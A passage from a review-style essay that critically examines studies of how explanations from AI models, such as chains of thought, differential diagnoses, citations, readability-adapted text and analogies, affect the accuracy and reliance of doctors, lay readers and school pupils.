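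The researchers did not test whether the gains for radiologists and non-specialists differed, so the results do not establish that explanations help only non-specialists. Both groups did well on most of the six X-rays in the analysis, and on the hardest one the marks seemed to help radiologists considerably too. More importantly, all the advice was correct. A doctor who agreed with everything would have had a perfect score, so the experiment could not show who is misled by bad advice. The explanations were also marks on an image, and written reasons might have worked differently.

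*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result for text. Lists of possible diagnoses from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased answers from the models greatly reduced the gain.

Wrong advice can mislead even specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, supposedly with the help of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms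 with wrong suggestions. The radiologists saw only a suggested category, without reasons, so experts can rely too much on advice even when it comes without a written explanation.

### Radiologists reading GPT-4's reasoning

General language models can give longer and more flexible explanations than the model Kayser and colleagues trained. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist read short descriptions and scans of the same 20 patients and wrote a diagnosis for each in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

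The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. The third output was a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
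| Standard output | 75% | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis (first on the list) | 65% | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges cover correct and incorrect explanations. GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations were never correct when its diagnosis was wrong, so that cell has only one figure.

Radiologists who read the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also more accurate than those who read the standard output, by 7.2 points, and those who read the differential diagnosis, by 9.7 points. These results suggest that written reasoning can help experts even when the model makes mistakes.

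Spitzer and colleagues argue that the steps in a chain of thought helped radiologists find errors in GPT-4's reasoning. That explains why radiologists did better with a chain of thought than with a differential diagnosis. It doesn't explain why they also did better than with the standard output, because they repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with a chain of thought as with the standard output, which gave almost no explanation. The gain over the standard output seems to have come mainly from radiologists accepting a larger share of the right diagnoses, and from having slightly more right diagnoses to accept.

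The chain of thought kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. However, they found no significant advantage when they included only the patients for whom all three outputs were equally right or wrong. They point out that this restriction excludes the patients for whom the format could have mattered most. With only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group and 20 patients, the study is too small to show how much of the benefit came from reading the reasoning.

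The differential diagnosis did surprisingly badly. Doctors use these lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but radiologists often accepted the first item even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. Length is unlikely to be the reason, since the lists averaged 209 words and the chains of thought 189.

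The X-ray model's text and GPT-4's chain of thought both seem to have led readers to accept more good advice. Kayser and colleagues' participants, who read the X-ray model's text, also accepted more bad advice, but the radiologists who read GPT-4's chain of thought did not. The radiologists were more expert, and they had to write a diagnosis instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one. They could also follow the steps in GPT-4's chain of thought, whereas the X-ray model's text described evidence for a finding the model had already produced. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered.

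### Planted errors and warnings

Another kind of training teaches doctors about AI instead of their own subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

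Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Using the recommendations was optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors lowered scores even though every doctor had taken the course. The trial had no group without the course, so the course may have prevented a larger drop.

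A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help doctors decide which recommendations to check. It used a similar design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the accuracy statement and the traffic light, but the result resembles the one for lay users, who were better at judging answers when a short phrase accurately signalled the model's confidence.

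### Citations as reasons to believe

Doctors can also check an answer against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians a system that answers questions with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors answered each question alone, read the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

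Whether the doctors kept or changed their answers was closely linked to whether they thought the sources supported the system's answer. When they were wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they thought none did. When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer 34.8% of the time if they thought at least one source supported the system's answer, and 92.0% of the time if they thought none did.

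The last two figures come from only 25 and 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive sources at random, so a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, the pattern is close to what Kayser and colleagues found with misleading explanations. Checking the evidence can help a doctor reject a wrong answer when the evidence plainly doesn't fit, but it can also make her more confident in a wrong answer when the evidence seems to fit. Providing the primary sources that fact-checkers asked for would not solve this by itself, because the reader still has to judge whether a real source supports the conclusion.

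### Length and layout

There is less evidence on how long an explanation for doctors should be. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) showed five laypeople and two doctors explanations of a model that predicts liver disease. The explanations were charts of how much each blood test had influenced the prediction, shown alone, with a general description by ChatGPT, or with a description that also used background information about the tests and the model's purpose. On a scale from 1 to 5, the laypeople's average rating of how well they understood rose from 1.55 for the charts alone to 2.64 with the general description and 3.28 with the one that used background information. The doctors' ratings were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2.

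In interviews, the doctors said they valued short, focused text more than elaboration, though they too rated the contextual text highest. The study had seven participants and did not test whether any of them had understood correctly, so this is only a hint that doctors prefer brevity and laypeople need more context.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung diseases with explanations laid out as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors trusted and liked highlighted text most, found decision trees the least demanding and took longest with flowcharts. Layout did not significantly affect their accuracy, but they were right more than 95% of the time on average even when the AI was less reliable, so the tasks were probably too easy to reveal a difference.

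## Learners and explanations written for their level

A pupil who asks a language model why the sky is blue wants to understand the sky, whereas a doctor reading an X-ray wants to know whether a finding is right. How the model arrived at its answer matters little to the pupil, who needs a true explanation she can follow. Leaving things out can help, but how much to leave out depends on what she already knows. A language model can in principle write a different explanation for each reader, and stating the reader's level in the prompt is the simplest way to get one.

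### Why-questions at three levels

Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, tested how well a language model can write explanations for a reader's level of education. They had GPT-4 generate about 30,000 why-questions from 50 examples, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. Removing duplicates and questions too specialised for a lay reader left 13,392. They then prompted GPT-4 to explain each one to three adults: one with elementary schooling, a layperson with a high-school education, and a graduate with a PhD in the subject of the question.

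In the first study, participants acting as educators read explanations of 400 questions and decided which level each one suited, without knowing the intended level. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority decided its level. Only about 50% of GPT-4's explanations matched the intended level, compared with about a third expected from guessing. Participants thought most of the explanations suited high school.

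For comparison, the researchers searched the web for explanations of 40 questions. They took the elementary ones from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", the high-school ones from blogs and pages for lay readers, and the graduate ones from research papers. Participants placed 79% of these at the intended level.

Participants judged some explanations to be above their intended level and others below it. GPT-4's elementary explanation of blood types mentioned antigens on the surface of red blood cells, and participants judged it suitable for high school. Its high-school explanation of the brain's folds used the terms "sulci" and "gyri", and participants thought it was for graduates. One participant also objected that its comparison with a computer chip required some knowledge of electronics. Participants placed the high-school explanation of why the sun rises in the east at elementary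 level.

Joshi and colleagues found that explanations that seemed simpler than intended tended to be for questions like those on the Reddit forum. They suggest that GPT-4 associates such questions with simple answers, whoever is asking. That is plausible, but some questions may also be hard to answer in a way that sounds advanced.

### Reading difficulty

The researchers also measured the explanations with standard formulas for reading difficulty. One of these, the Flesch reading ease score, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

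score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. A score of 90 to 100 suits fifth grade, 50 to 60 suits grades 10 to 12, and 30 to 50 suits college.

| Average for GPT-4's explanations | Elementary | High school | Graduate | No level requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Words per sentence | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
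| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% | 50% |
| Flesch score | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |

GPT-4's explanations for more educated readers were longer, used rarer words and scored as harder to read, and these differences were statistically significant. But the elementary version, written for someone who had learned about as much as a fourth-grader, had an average score suited to grades 10 to 12. The other two versions both averaged in the college band. On another formula, Linsear Write, all three averages fall in the same band, from 11th grade to college.

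Joshi and colleagues call this "interpretation collapse" and describe the three versions as indistinguishable in grade level. That slightly overstates the similarity, since the elementary version's Flesch score falls in an easier band than the other two. More importantly, the elementary version was still much too hard. Two smaller open models, from Meta and Alibaba, showed a similar pattern, while a small DeepSeek model wrote at college level for all three readers.

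GPT-4 mainly changed its vocabulary. Its sentences for elementary readers were only 1.6 words shorter than those for graduates, which accounts for less than two of the 19 points between the two readability scores. A text with 18-word sentences reaches the fifth-grade band only if almost all its words have one syllable. Asking for short sentences might therefore help more than naming a school level, though the study didn't test this.

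When the prompt specified no level, GPT-4's explanations were nearly as short as the elementary ones but harder to read than the high-school ones. This suits beginners poorly because they get little text and many unfamiliar words.

These formulas can't measure how hard an idea is. "Light is a wave" scores as extremely easy, although few beginners could say what it means. Salvi, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding LLM Generated Biomedical Lay Summaries*, also found that automatic measures didn't always agree with human judgements. But the educators' judgements were more closely related to an explanation's length than to its Flesch score, so the educators may have mistaken some explanations for advanced ones because they were long.

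### Whether readers find something new

In the second study, learners judged the explanations for themselves. Joshi and colleagues counted an explanation as informative if it introduced a concept the reader didn't know and the reader could connect that concept to something she did know.

Suppose a reader with high-school physics asks why the sky is blue. One explanation is that, at a solar zenith angle of 90°, Rayleigh scattering causes only a third of the blue overhead. This fails the second part of the test because it gives her new terms but nothing to connect them to. Another explanation is that sunlight sometimes hits little bits of air and gets scattered. This fails the first part because she already knows it.

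The participants were adults with elementary schooling, a high-school education, or a graduate degree in physics or psychology. Five people from each group answered each of 40 questions. They started with an explanation at a random level. If it contained nothing new, they got the next harder version, and if they couldn't connect the new concept to anything, they got the next easier one.

GPT-4's explanations worked best for the least educated readers. For physics graduates, only 19% of questions got an explanation that was both informative and written for graduates. Across all groups, explanations from the web were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms. The researchers had used only GPT-4 explanations that the educators had placed at the intended level, so an explanation can seem to be written for graduates and still tell them nothing new.

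The figure for physicists is low partly because Joshi and colleagues kept only questions that lay people thought they could answer with some help, so a physicist would already know many of the answers. But this can't be the whole reason, because the explanations from the web did better with graduates too.

The test also counts an explanation as uninformative if it only clarifies a familiar idea. One participant with a high-school education wrote that an explanation of day and night had refined their understanding, but it counted as uninformative because they already knew that the Earth rotates. No one checked what participants had learned, so given the illusion of explanatory depth, some may have thought they had connected a new concept when they hadn't.

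### How far the comparison is fair

The comparison with explanations from the web put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. Two of the researchers, who knew which level they were looking for, searched for each explanation independently and then agreed on the most plausible one, while each GPT-4 explanation was a single attempt. The comparison shows that people can find explanations suited to a reader's level, but not that people write them better than GPT-4 does. To test that, the researchers could have chosen the best of several GPT-4 explanations in the same way.

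August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, did something similar with GPT-3, an even older model. They asked it to summarize research papers for 14 audiences, from first-graders to college-educated adults, then used a program to rank the summaries by complexity and kept the simplest and the most complex. On average, 28% of the words in the simplest summaries were outside the 1,000 most common, compared with 51% in the most complex. The gap between levels was smaller for GPT-4's explanations (43% and 55%), though the word lists and texts differed. Producing many versions and choosing among them may therefore work better than relying on one prompt.

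The prompts in ELI-Why also contained no sample explanations. Readers could not ask follow-up questions, whereas a pupil using a chatbot can ask what an antigen is. GPT-4 had been adding scenes such as children playing in the park, so the researchers told it not to use "ornamental words". They wanted to test whether GPT-4 adapted the content as well as the style, but the instruction may have removed some of the examples that help beginners most.

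The version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, and newer models follow instructions better. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini wrote 72 explanations of plans that divide jobs between robots and people on a building site or a farm. Each explanation was for an AI expert, an expert in finance or administration, or a non-expert.

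Five people with a computer science background then tried to identify the intended audience of each explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, compared with 33% by chance. They had the most trouble with explanations for non-experts, recognising 36.7% of them for the building site and 23.3% for the farm.

Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the explanations for non-experts contained too many technical terms, such as "Pareto optimality" (a plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better in one respect, such as cost, without being worse in another). But their sample prompt included an instruction to explain this idea to every audience. They also combined each audience with every choice of tone, detail and format, so half of the explanations for non-experts came from prompts that specified a precise, technical tone, which gave readers good reason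 to think those explanations were for experts.

The results suggest that naming the audience has a limited effect when the prompt's other instructions call for a different kind of writing. They provide little evidence of how well Gemini can write for a beginner without such conflicting instructions.

### Plain summaries for people who know the subject

Even a model that writes at the intended level may leave out something the reader needs. August and colleagues examined this problem with summaries of ten research papers that had been popular on Reddit. In their first study, a science writer wrote one summary of each paper for high-school students and one for college-educated adults, and took a third from sentences in the paper. Each of 199 crowdworkers read one summary at each level and rated how familiar they were with the topic.

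People who had never heard of the topic much preferred the simplest version. On a five-point scale, they rated it 1.5 points easier to read than the version from the paper, and were 1.2 points more confident that they had understood it. They also found it more interesting and more valuable. Those who knew the topic best rated all three versions about equally.

The summaries had five sections, which readers opened by clicking. Readers with the most knowledge skipped about 0.7 more sections of the simplest version than of the version from the paper. Across the three studies, people most often skipped the section on the limitations of the research. A knowledgeable reader may skim a plain summary because it looks easy, and so miss the reasons to doubt the findings.

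The evidence for this is thin. In the first study, only 26 of the 597 ratings came from readers with the highest reported level of familiarity, or about nine for each version. Readers also skipped only about one section for every nine summaries. And because the researchers measured confidence instead of comprehension, the beginners may have felt they understood the simplest version better without doing so.

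August and colleagues report the same general pattern in two further studies, with 191 and 203 crowdworkers, that used summaries written by models. The simplest versions suited people who knew little, while those who knew more skipped more of them. However, one of the researchers had first checked the summaries and replaced any that contained errors, which nobody does for a learner using a chatbot. In the second study, 14 of 120 generated passages had to be replaced.

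In the third study, the researchers wanted the simple summaries to explain difficult details instead of dropping them. These summaries averaged about 1,000 words, twice the length of the version from the paper, but they still lost some content. One paper described tiny organisms that could serve as sugar-free factories for biofuels and chemicals. The researchers' example of a simple sentence mentions creating the organisms without sugar, but not what they would produce.

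Education researchers call a stronger version of this pattern the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices becomes less useful as they learn more and can eventually hinder them. For example, someone new to algebra learns well from a solved equation that shows every step. But a student who can already solve such equations has to read steps she doesn't need and compare them with her own method, which leaves her less attention for anything new.

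August and colleagues found only part of this effect. Readers who knew the topic gained nothing from the simplest version, but they didn't rate it as worse, and the only sign of harm was that they skipped sections. The physics graduates in ELI-Why had a different problem. The explanations told them little they didn't already know, but the extra guidance didn't get in their way.

### Missing qualifications

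Simplifying a scientific finding can also change its meaning, because findings usually apply to certain people under certain conditions, and a short summary can easily leave those limits out. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, discuss sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many people benefit or which ones. Scientists write such sentences, and language models often do too when they summarise. A scientist may supply the missing limits from memory, but a beginner may take the sentence to apply to everyone.

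Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They analysed 4,900 summaries, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times higher in summaries by models than in summaries by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

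Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give a probability of about 55% for the models. The models would then be less than three times as likely to overgeneralise, which is still a large difference.

Their results give little reason to expect that better prompts or newer models will solve the problem. Asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation about twice as likely as asking for a simple summary, and newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. A student who asks a chatbot to be accurate may therefore get a more sweeping summary and trust it more.

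PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* describes the study's limits. The study covered only a few types of prompt and mostly medical research. Experts wrote the human summaries, which may not resemble those written for the general public. Human writers might also make more sweeping statements when writing for that audience.

A learner can rarely notice a missing qualification, because the sentence makes sense without it. Readability formulas don't help, since a sentence usually scores as easier once its conditions are removed. For example, "The drug prevents strokes" is easier to read than "in this trial, adults over 60 who took the drug had slightly fewer strokes", but it makes a broader and stronger claim.

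The theory in *How people detect incomplete explanations* predicts that an explanation seems complete when the reader can picture it as a single situation. A chain in which A causes B and B causes C should therefore seem more complete than an explanation in which A causes B and C separately. If the theory is right, readers could find it especially hard to notice what is missing when an explanation reduces a complicated subject to one neat chain.

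### Fewer causes or rougher ones

A writer can simplify an explanation by leaving out some causes or by describing each one less precisely. Before language models were in wide use, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) compared these options in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, using the song recommender that Miller's survey describes.

The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to songs the system had picked for them and read paper sheets explaining the choices. The most accurate sheets described the system's actual method, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. The least accurate ones replaced it with a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. The more complete sets added an overview of the whole process and showed more of the listeners with similar tastes whose choices the system had used.

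Accurate and complete explanations worked best, but people given accurate but incomplete ones were among those who understood the system least. They concentrated on the complicated sheet about each song and had no overview to fit it into. People who had the overview looked at it more often when their song sheets were simpler.

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that designers who have to simplify an explanation should keep it complete and make its parts less precise. However, the three people who trusted their explanations least were all in the group with complete but inaccurate ones. One of them couldn't see why loudness kept appearing as the reason.

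The study had only four or five people in each group, so its findings are tentative. Its participants were also learning about a system, not a school subject. Still, the advice seems useful for some lessons. For example, a short explanation of why eating less beef helps the climate could give one plain sentence each to methane, land use and deforestation, rather than explain only methane in detail.

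Simplifying a description needs more care when it makes the description false, since a student may have to unlearn it later. "Deforestation releases carbon" is rough but true, while "the drug prevents strokes" may be false for most people who read it.

### Letting readers choose how much detail they get

Readers can also state their preferences instead of leaving the model to infer them. In another part of *Mind the Prompt*, 32 people read an explanation, written for their own group, of a robot plan. They then chose the level of detail, tone and format they preferred and read a second version.

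The 19 experts in AI or in finance and management first received detailed explanations for the building-site plan, but 12 of them described theirs as summaries. "Detailed" evidently meant something different to them than in the prompt. With the second version, 21 of the AI experts' 45 ratings rose and 10 fell. Among non-experts, 16 ratings rose and 13 fell, and the four finance and management experts lowered their ratings more often than they raised them. The questions also changed between versions, from how appropriate the explanation was to whether it was better, so even the improvement among AI experts is uncertain.

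Explanations can also start with a summary and let readers open further detail. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* tested this with explanations of a model's training data. People who got all the detail at once didn't consistently write better critiques than those who got summaries. People who could reveal the detail in steps took in much more of it than those who got summaries, and reported about the same mental effort.

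A beginner could use such an explanation without having to read everything at once, and someone who knows the subject could go straight to the limitations. But participants found summaries more comfortable, and a learner who feels she has understood may never open the rest.

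## Analogies and examples for non-experts

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that the examples and analogies GPT-4 often adds to its explanations can help students learn and help users check a model's reasons. An example is an instance of what is being explained, while an analogy compares it with something else. Most of the relevant experiments have tested analogies, and few separate the analogy's effect from that of the rest of the explanation.

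### How analogies help and mislead

In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different things, even if the things have little in common. A reader who sees the match can draw conclusions about the new case from the familiar one. Some may be false, because the two cases never match in every respect.

For example, programming teachers often compare a variable, a named place where a program stores a value, to a labelled box.

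| Box | Variable | Does the relation carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label shows which box to open | The name shows which value to fetch | Yes |
| You can look inside without changing the contents | The program can read the value without changing it | Yes |
| You can swap the contents for something else | The program can replace the value | Yes |
| A box can hold several things at once | A simple variable holds one value at a time | No |
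| Moving an item to another box empties the first | Copying a value to another variable leaves the first unchanged | No |

Suppose a variable called "score" holds 5 and the program sets it to 8. A beginner who pictures the variable as a box may think it now holds both numbers. *Flawed but Memorable* (Bernstein and Sibia, 2026) cites earlier research on this misconception. If the program then copies "score" into "best", the beginner may expect "score" to be empty, but both variables hold 8.

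Bernstein and Sibia point out that checking an analogy requires knowing both of the things it compares. A beginner who is told that a variable is like a box knows how boxes work, but to see where the comparison fails, she would also have to know how variables work, which is what she is trying to learn.

### Analogies from everyday knowledge

He, Balayn and colleagues (2022), in *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!*, proposed using analogies to explain the predictions of AI image classifiers. Some explanations name the features that influenced a prediction, such as "cribriform and fused glands" for prostate cancer. Few laypeople know what such glands are. The researchers suggest adding that the glands indicate cancer just as a horn on the head identifies a unicorn. The reader still doesn't know what the glands are or why they indicate cancer, but she learns that they are strong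 evidence.

To collect such analogies, the researchers had 100 crowdworkers write six each. Half of the workers explained why a food was high or low in calories, and half explained why a picture showed a certain kind of room. They filled in templates that expressed different strengths of evidence, from a definite sign to a contradiction. Five experts with at least a basic knowledge of machine learning then rated a sample of 294 of the 600 analogies.

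Many of the analogies were false. Raters judged the analogy factually correct as written in 198 of 358 valid ratings, and correct with its two parts swapped in another 49. The paper gives the combined share as 79.7%, but 247 out of 358 is 69%, which fits its later remark that about a third were incorrect.

The experts rated the factually correct analogies high on average for familiarity (4.19 out of 5) and simplicity (4.11), but lower for how similar the relations were (3.01) and how well the things being compared matched (2.66). Helpfulness averaged 3.23 and correlated more strongly with simplicity (r = 0.47) than with the similarity of the relations (r = 0.37), even though an analogy depends on its relations.

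The experts also disagreed about which analogies were helpful. One analogy compared lemon, which is seldom found in high-calorie food, to hair, which is irrelevant for recognising a human. The relations don't match, because lemon is evidence against a high-calorie meal, while hair is supposed to be no evidence either way. Two experts still rated this analogy 5 for helpfulness, while the others rated it 1 or 2. The raters all knew something about AI and could understand the statement about lemon without help, so their ratings are not evidence that analogies help laypeople understand.

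### A test with skin lesions

*Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether analogies help laypeople use an AI's advice. In the study, 280 crowdworkers, most with no knowledge or experience of skin cancer, judged whether the skin lesions in 14 pictures were benign or malignant. They answered for each picture on their own, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI's prediction was correct for 10 of the 14 pictures.

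The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 53 to 62. The first group saw only the prediction. The second also saw the features that had influenced it, such as streaks in the lesion, and whether each was strong or moderate evidence. The third read a sentence on what each feature indicated, for example that one type of streak is definitely a sign of malignancy, so its absence supports a benign prediction. The fourth read the same sentence followed by an analogy, for example that a beak is definitely a sign of a bird. The fifth read the sentence and could click a button to see the analogy.

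| What participants saw | Understanding (0–1) | Found the analogies helpful | Switched to the AI's answer when only it was right | Kept their answer when only they were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | Not measured | Not applicable | 53% | 32% |
| Features and strength of evidence | 0.55 | Not applicable | 49% | 48% |
| Sentence | 0.58 | Not applicable | 70% | 35% |
| Sentence and analogy | 0.56 | 24.5% | 54% | 39% |
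| Sentence, analogy on request | 0.52 | 51.6% | 58% | 43% |

Analogies did not improve understanding. After the task, participants selected the features they associated with malignant and with benign lesions, and the four groups with explanations scored about the same (p = 0.616). The F1 score used here rewards selecting the right features and penalises selecting wrong ones. Tossing a coin for each feature would average about 0.49, and selecting every feature for both kinds of lesion would score 0.69. Participants therefore seem to have learned little from any of the explanations, and the score is a crude measure of what they did learn. The analogies were also unlikely to help with this test, since thinking of a bird's beak does not make it easier to remember which streaks are dangerous.

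About half of participants found the analogies helpful when they appeared on request, compared with about a quarter when they always appeared. The most common complaint was that participants couldn't connect the everyday comparison with the medical feature. One participant said the analogies were "essentially saying water is wet". Participants who found the analogies more helpful also trusted the AI more (r = 0.30), but they didn't use its advice any differently.

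For reliance, the sentence worked best without an analogy. Participants who read only the sentence were significantly more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one than those who also read an analogy. The two groups' explanations differed only in the analogy, so the comparison isolates its effect unusually well. He et al. suggest that some participants found the analogies implausible and so trusted the predictions less.

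They also warn that the sentence alone may cause overreliance, because participants who read it kept only 35% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. However, those who saw only the prediction kept even fewer, and the differences between groups on this measure were not significant. Overall accuracy ranged only from 62% to 65% across groups, below the 71% that participants would have scored by accepting every prediction.

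These results may not apply to better analogies. The researchers selected 37 analogies by hand but paired them with features at random, matching only the strength and direction of the evidence, so some pairings could mislead. For example, an animal without a beak can't be a bird, but a lesion without the dangerous type of streak can still be malignant. A teacher or a language model could instead write an analogy for a particular feature and explain why that feature matters, which might help readers more.

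### Analogies written by GPT-4o for school pupils

Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, tested analogies by OpenAI's GPT-4o in a Chinese high school. GPT-4o wrote three analogies for each of ten concepts from physics and biology, and the researchers judged 16 of the 30 correct. Some of the incorrect analogies claimed a similarity that didn't exist, and others gave the same object different roles. Adding rules against these errors to the prompt did not raise the share of correct analogies. When GPT-4o chose the best of three analogies for each concept, 60% of its choices were correct.

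The researchers then gave pupils aged 15 to 17 a test on four concepts they had not yet studied. Half read textbook explanations, and the other half read the same explanations with an analogy before each one. The analysis covers 44 pupils, 22 in each group, who answered 20 multiple-choice questions.

Pupils who read analogies did significantly better on the biology questions (p = 0.042) but not on the physics ones. The difference may be due to the particular analogies and passages rather than the school subjects. The researchers considered both biology analogies correct and satisfying, but they had deliberately included a faulty analogy for nuclear fission and fusion. The other physics analogy, for wave-particle duality, was logically sound but required pupils to imagine things that don't exist. Pupils also said the physics passages were short enough to understand without help, whereas the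 analogies gave them an overview of the longer biology passages. A plain summary might have given them the same overview, but the experiment did not include one.

Analogies also made pupils more confident in both subjects. On wave-particle duality, their confidence rose significantly but their accuracy did not. However, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy whether pupils read the analogies or only the textbook.

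One biology analogy, for the immune response, seems to have misled pupils because it covered the release of antibodies but not the recognition of antigens, the molecules that mark an invader. The textbook explained that B cells and other cells recognise antigens, while plasma cells release antibodies against them. On one question, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower with the analogy, a difference of about six pupils. Some answers suggested that pupils thought plasma cells recognise antigens. Two of the four pupils interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first and didn't return to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

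### What teachers changed

Shao and colleagues next gave new analogies to a physics teacher and a biology teacher. For a week, each teacher used analogies with one class of 25 and taught another class of 25 without them. The physics teacher chose two of four analogies, and the biology teacher chose four of nine.

The biology teacher rejected an analogy between catalysis, which speeds up chemical reactions, and a high-speed elevator. She was already comparing the way proteins transport substances to a conveyor belt, and pupils might have confused the two functions because an elevator also transports things. In another analogy, the physics teacher replaced jigsaw pieces with screen pixels, which he thought pupils knew better.

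GPT-4o had also compared antibodies to security guards who detect and eliminate intruders. The biology teacher changed "eliminate" to "capture", because real guards don't kill people. "Capture" also describes antibodies better, since they bind to germs. But in her version the guards then send the intruders to the police or lecture them on their behaviour, which has no clear counterpart in the immune system.

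Her best change was to replace an analogy she disliked. When amino acids join to form a protein, they lose a water molecule at each link. GPT-4o had compared this to combining building materials, which doesn't require losing anything. She instead asked pupils to imagine joining three classrooms by knocking down the two walls between them, just as three amino acids lose two water molecules when they form two links.

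Both teachers thought the classes with analogies did better, though the biology teacher saw no clear difference on simpler concepts. The physics teacher reported that his class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework assignment. He attributed the gap to the other class confusing average and instantaneous velocity, which GPT-4o had compared to a video and a snapshot. But the teachers knew which class had the analogies, and with only one pair, other differences between the classes could explain the result.

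Before the lessons, both teachers had advised using analogies for only part of a concept. The physics teacher said that falling dominoes could represent a nuclear chain reaction, but that he knew of no everyday counterpart for the conversion of mass into energy. A teacher can explain what the analogy leaves out, but a pupil studying alone with a chatbot may not realise that anything is missing.

### Beginners and more advanced students

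Bernstein and Sibia describe an experiment that compared students with different backgrounds. Cao and colleagues taught some programming topics with a brief analogy from the instructor and others without one. The analogy significantly improved results only for recursion, in which a function solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of the problem until it reaches one it can solve directly. The gain did not last into later exams.

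Students not majoring in computing gained more from the recursion analogy, while computing majors sometimes did worse, particularly when they had to apply an everyday comparison to a technical task. This resembles the expertise reversal effect and supports the claim that illustration helps people who lack the background. However, the evidence covers only one topic over a short time, and the analogies came from instructors instead of language models.

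Bernstein and Sibia tested analogies from newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They asked ten students to criticise explanations of recursion and of linked lists, which store items so that each points to the next. Some were analogies based on the students' interests, such as chess or baking. Most students found these more engaging or memorable than the technical explanations, but some trusted them less.

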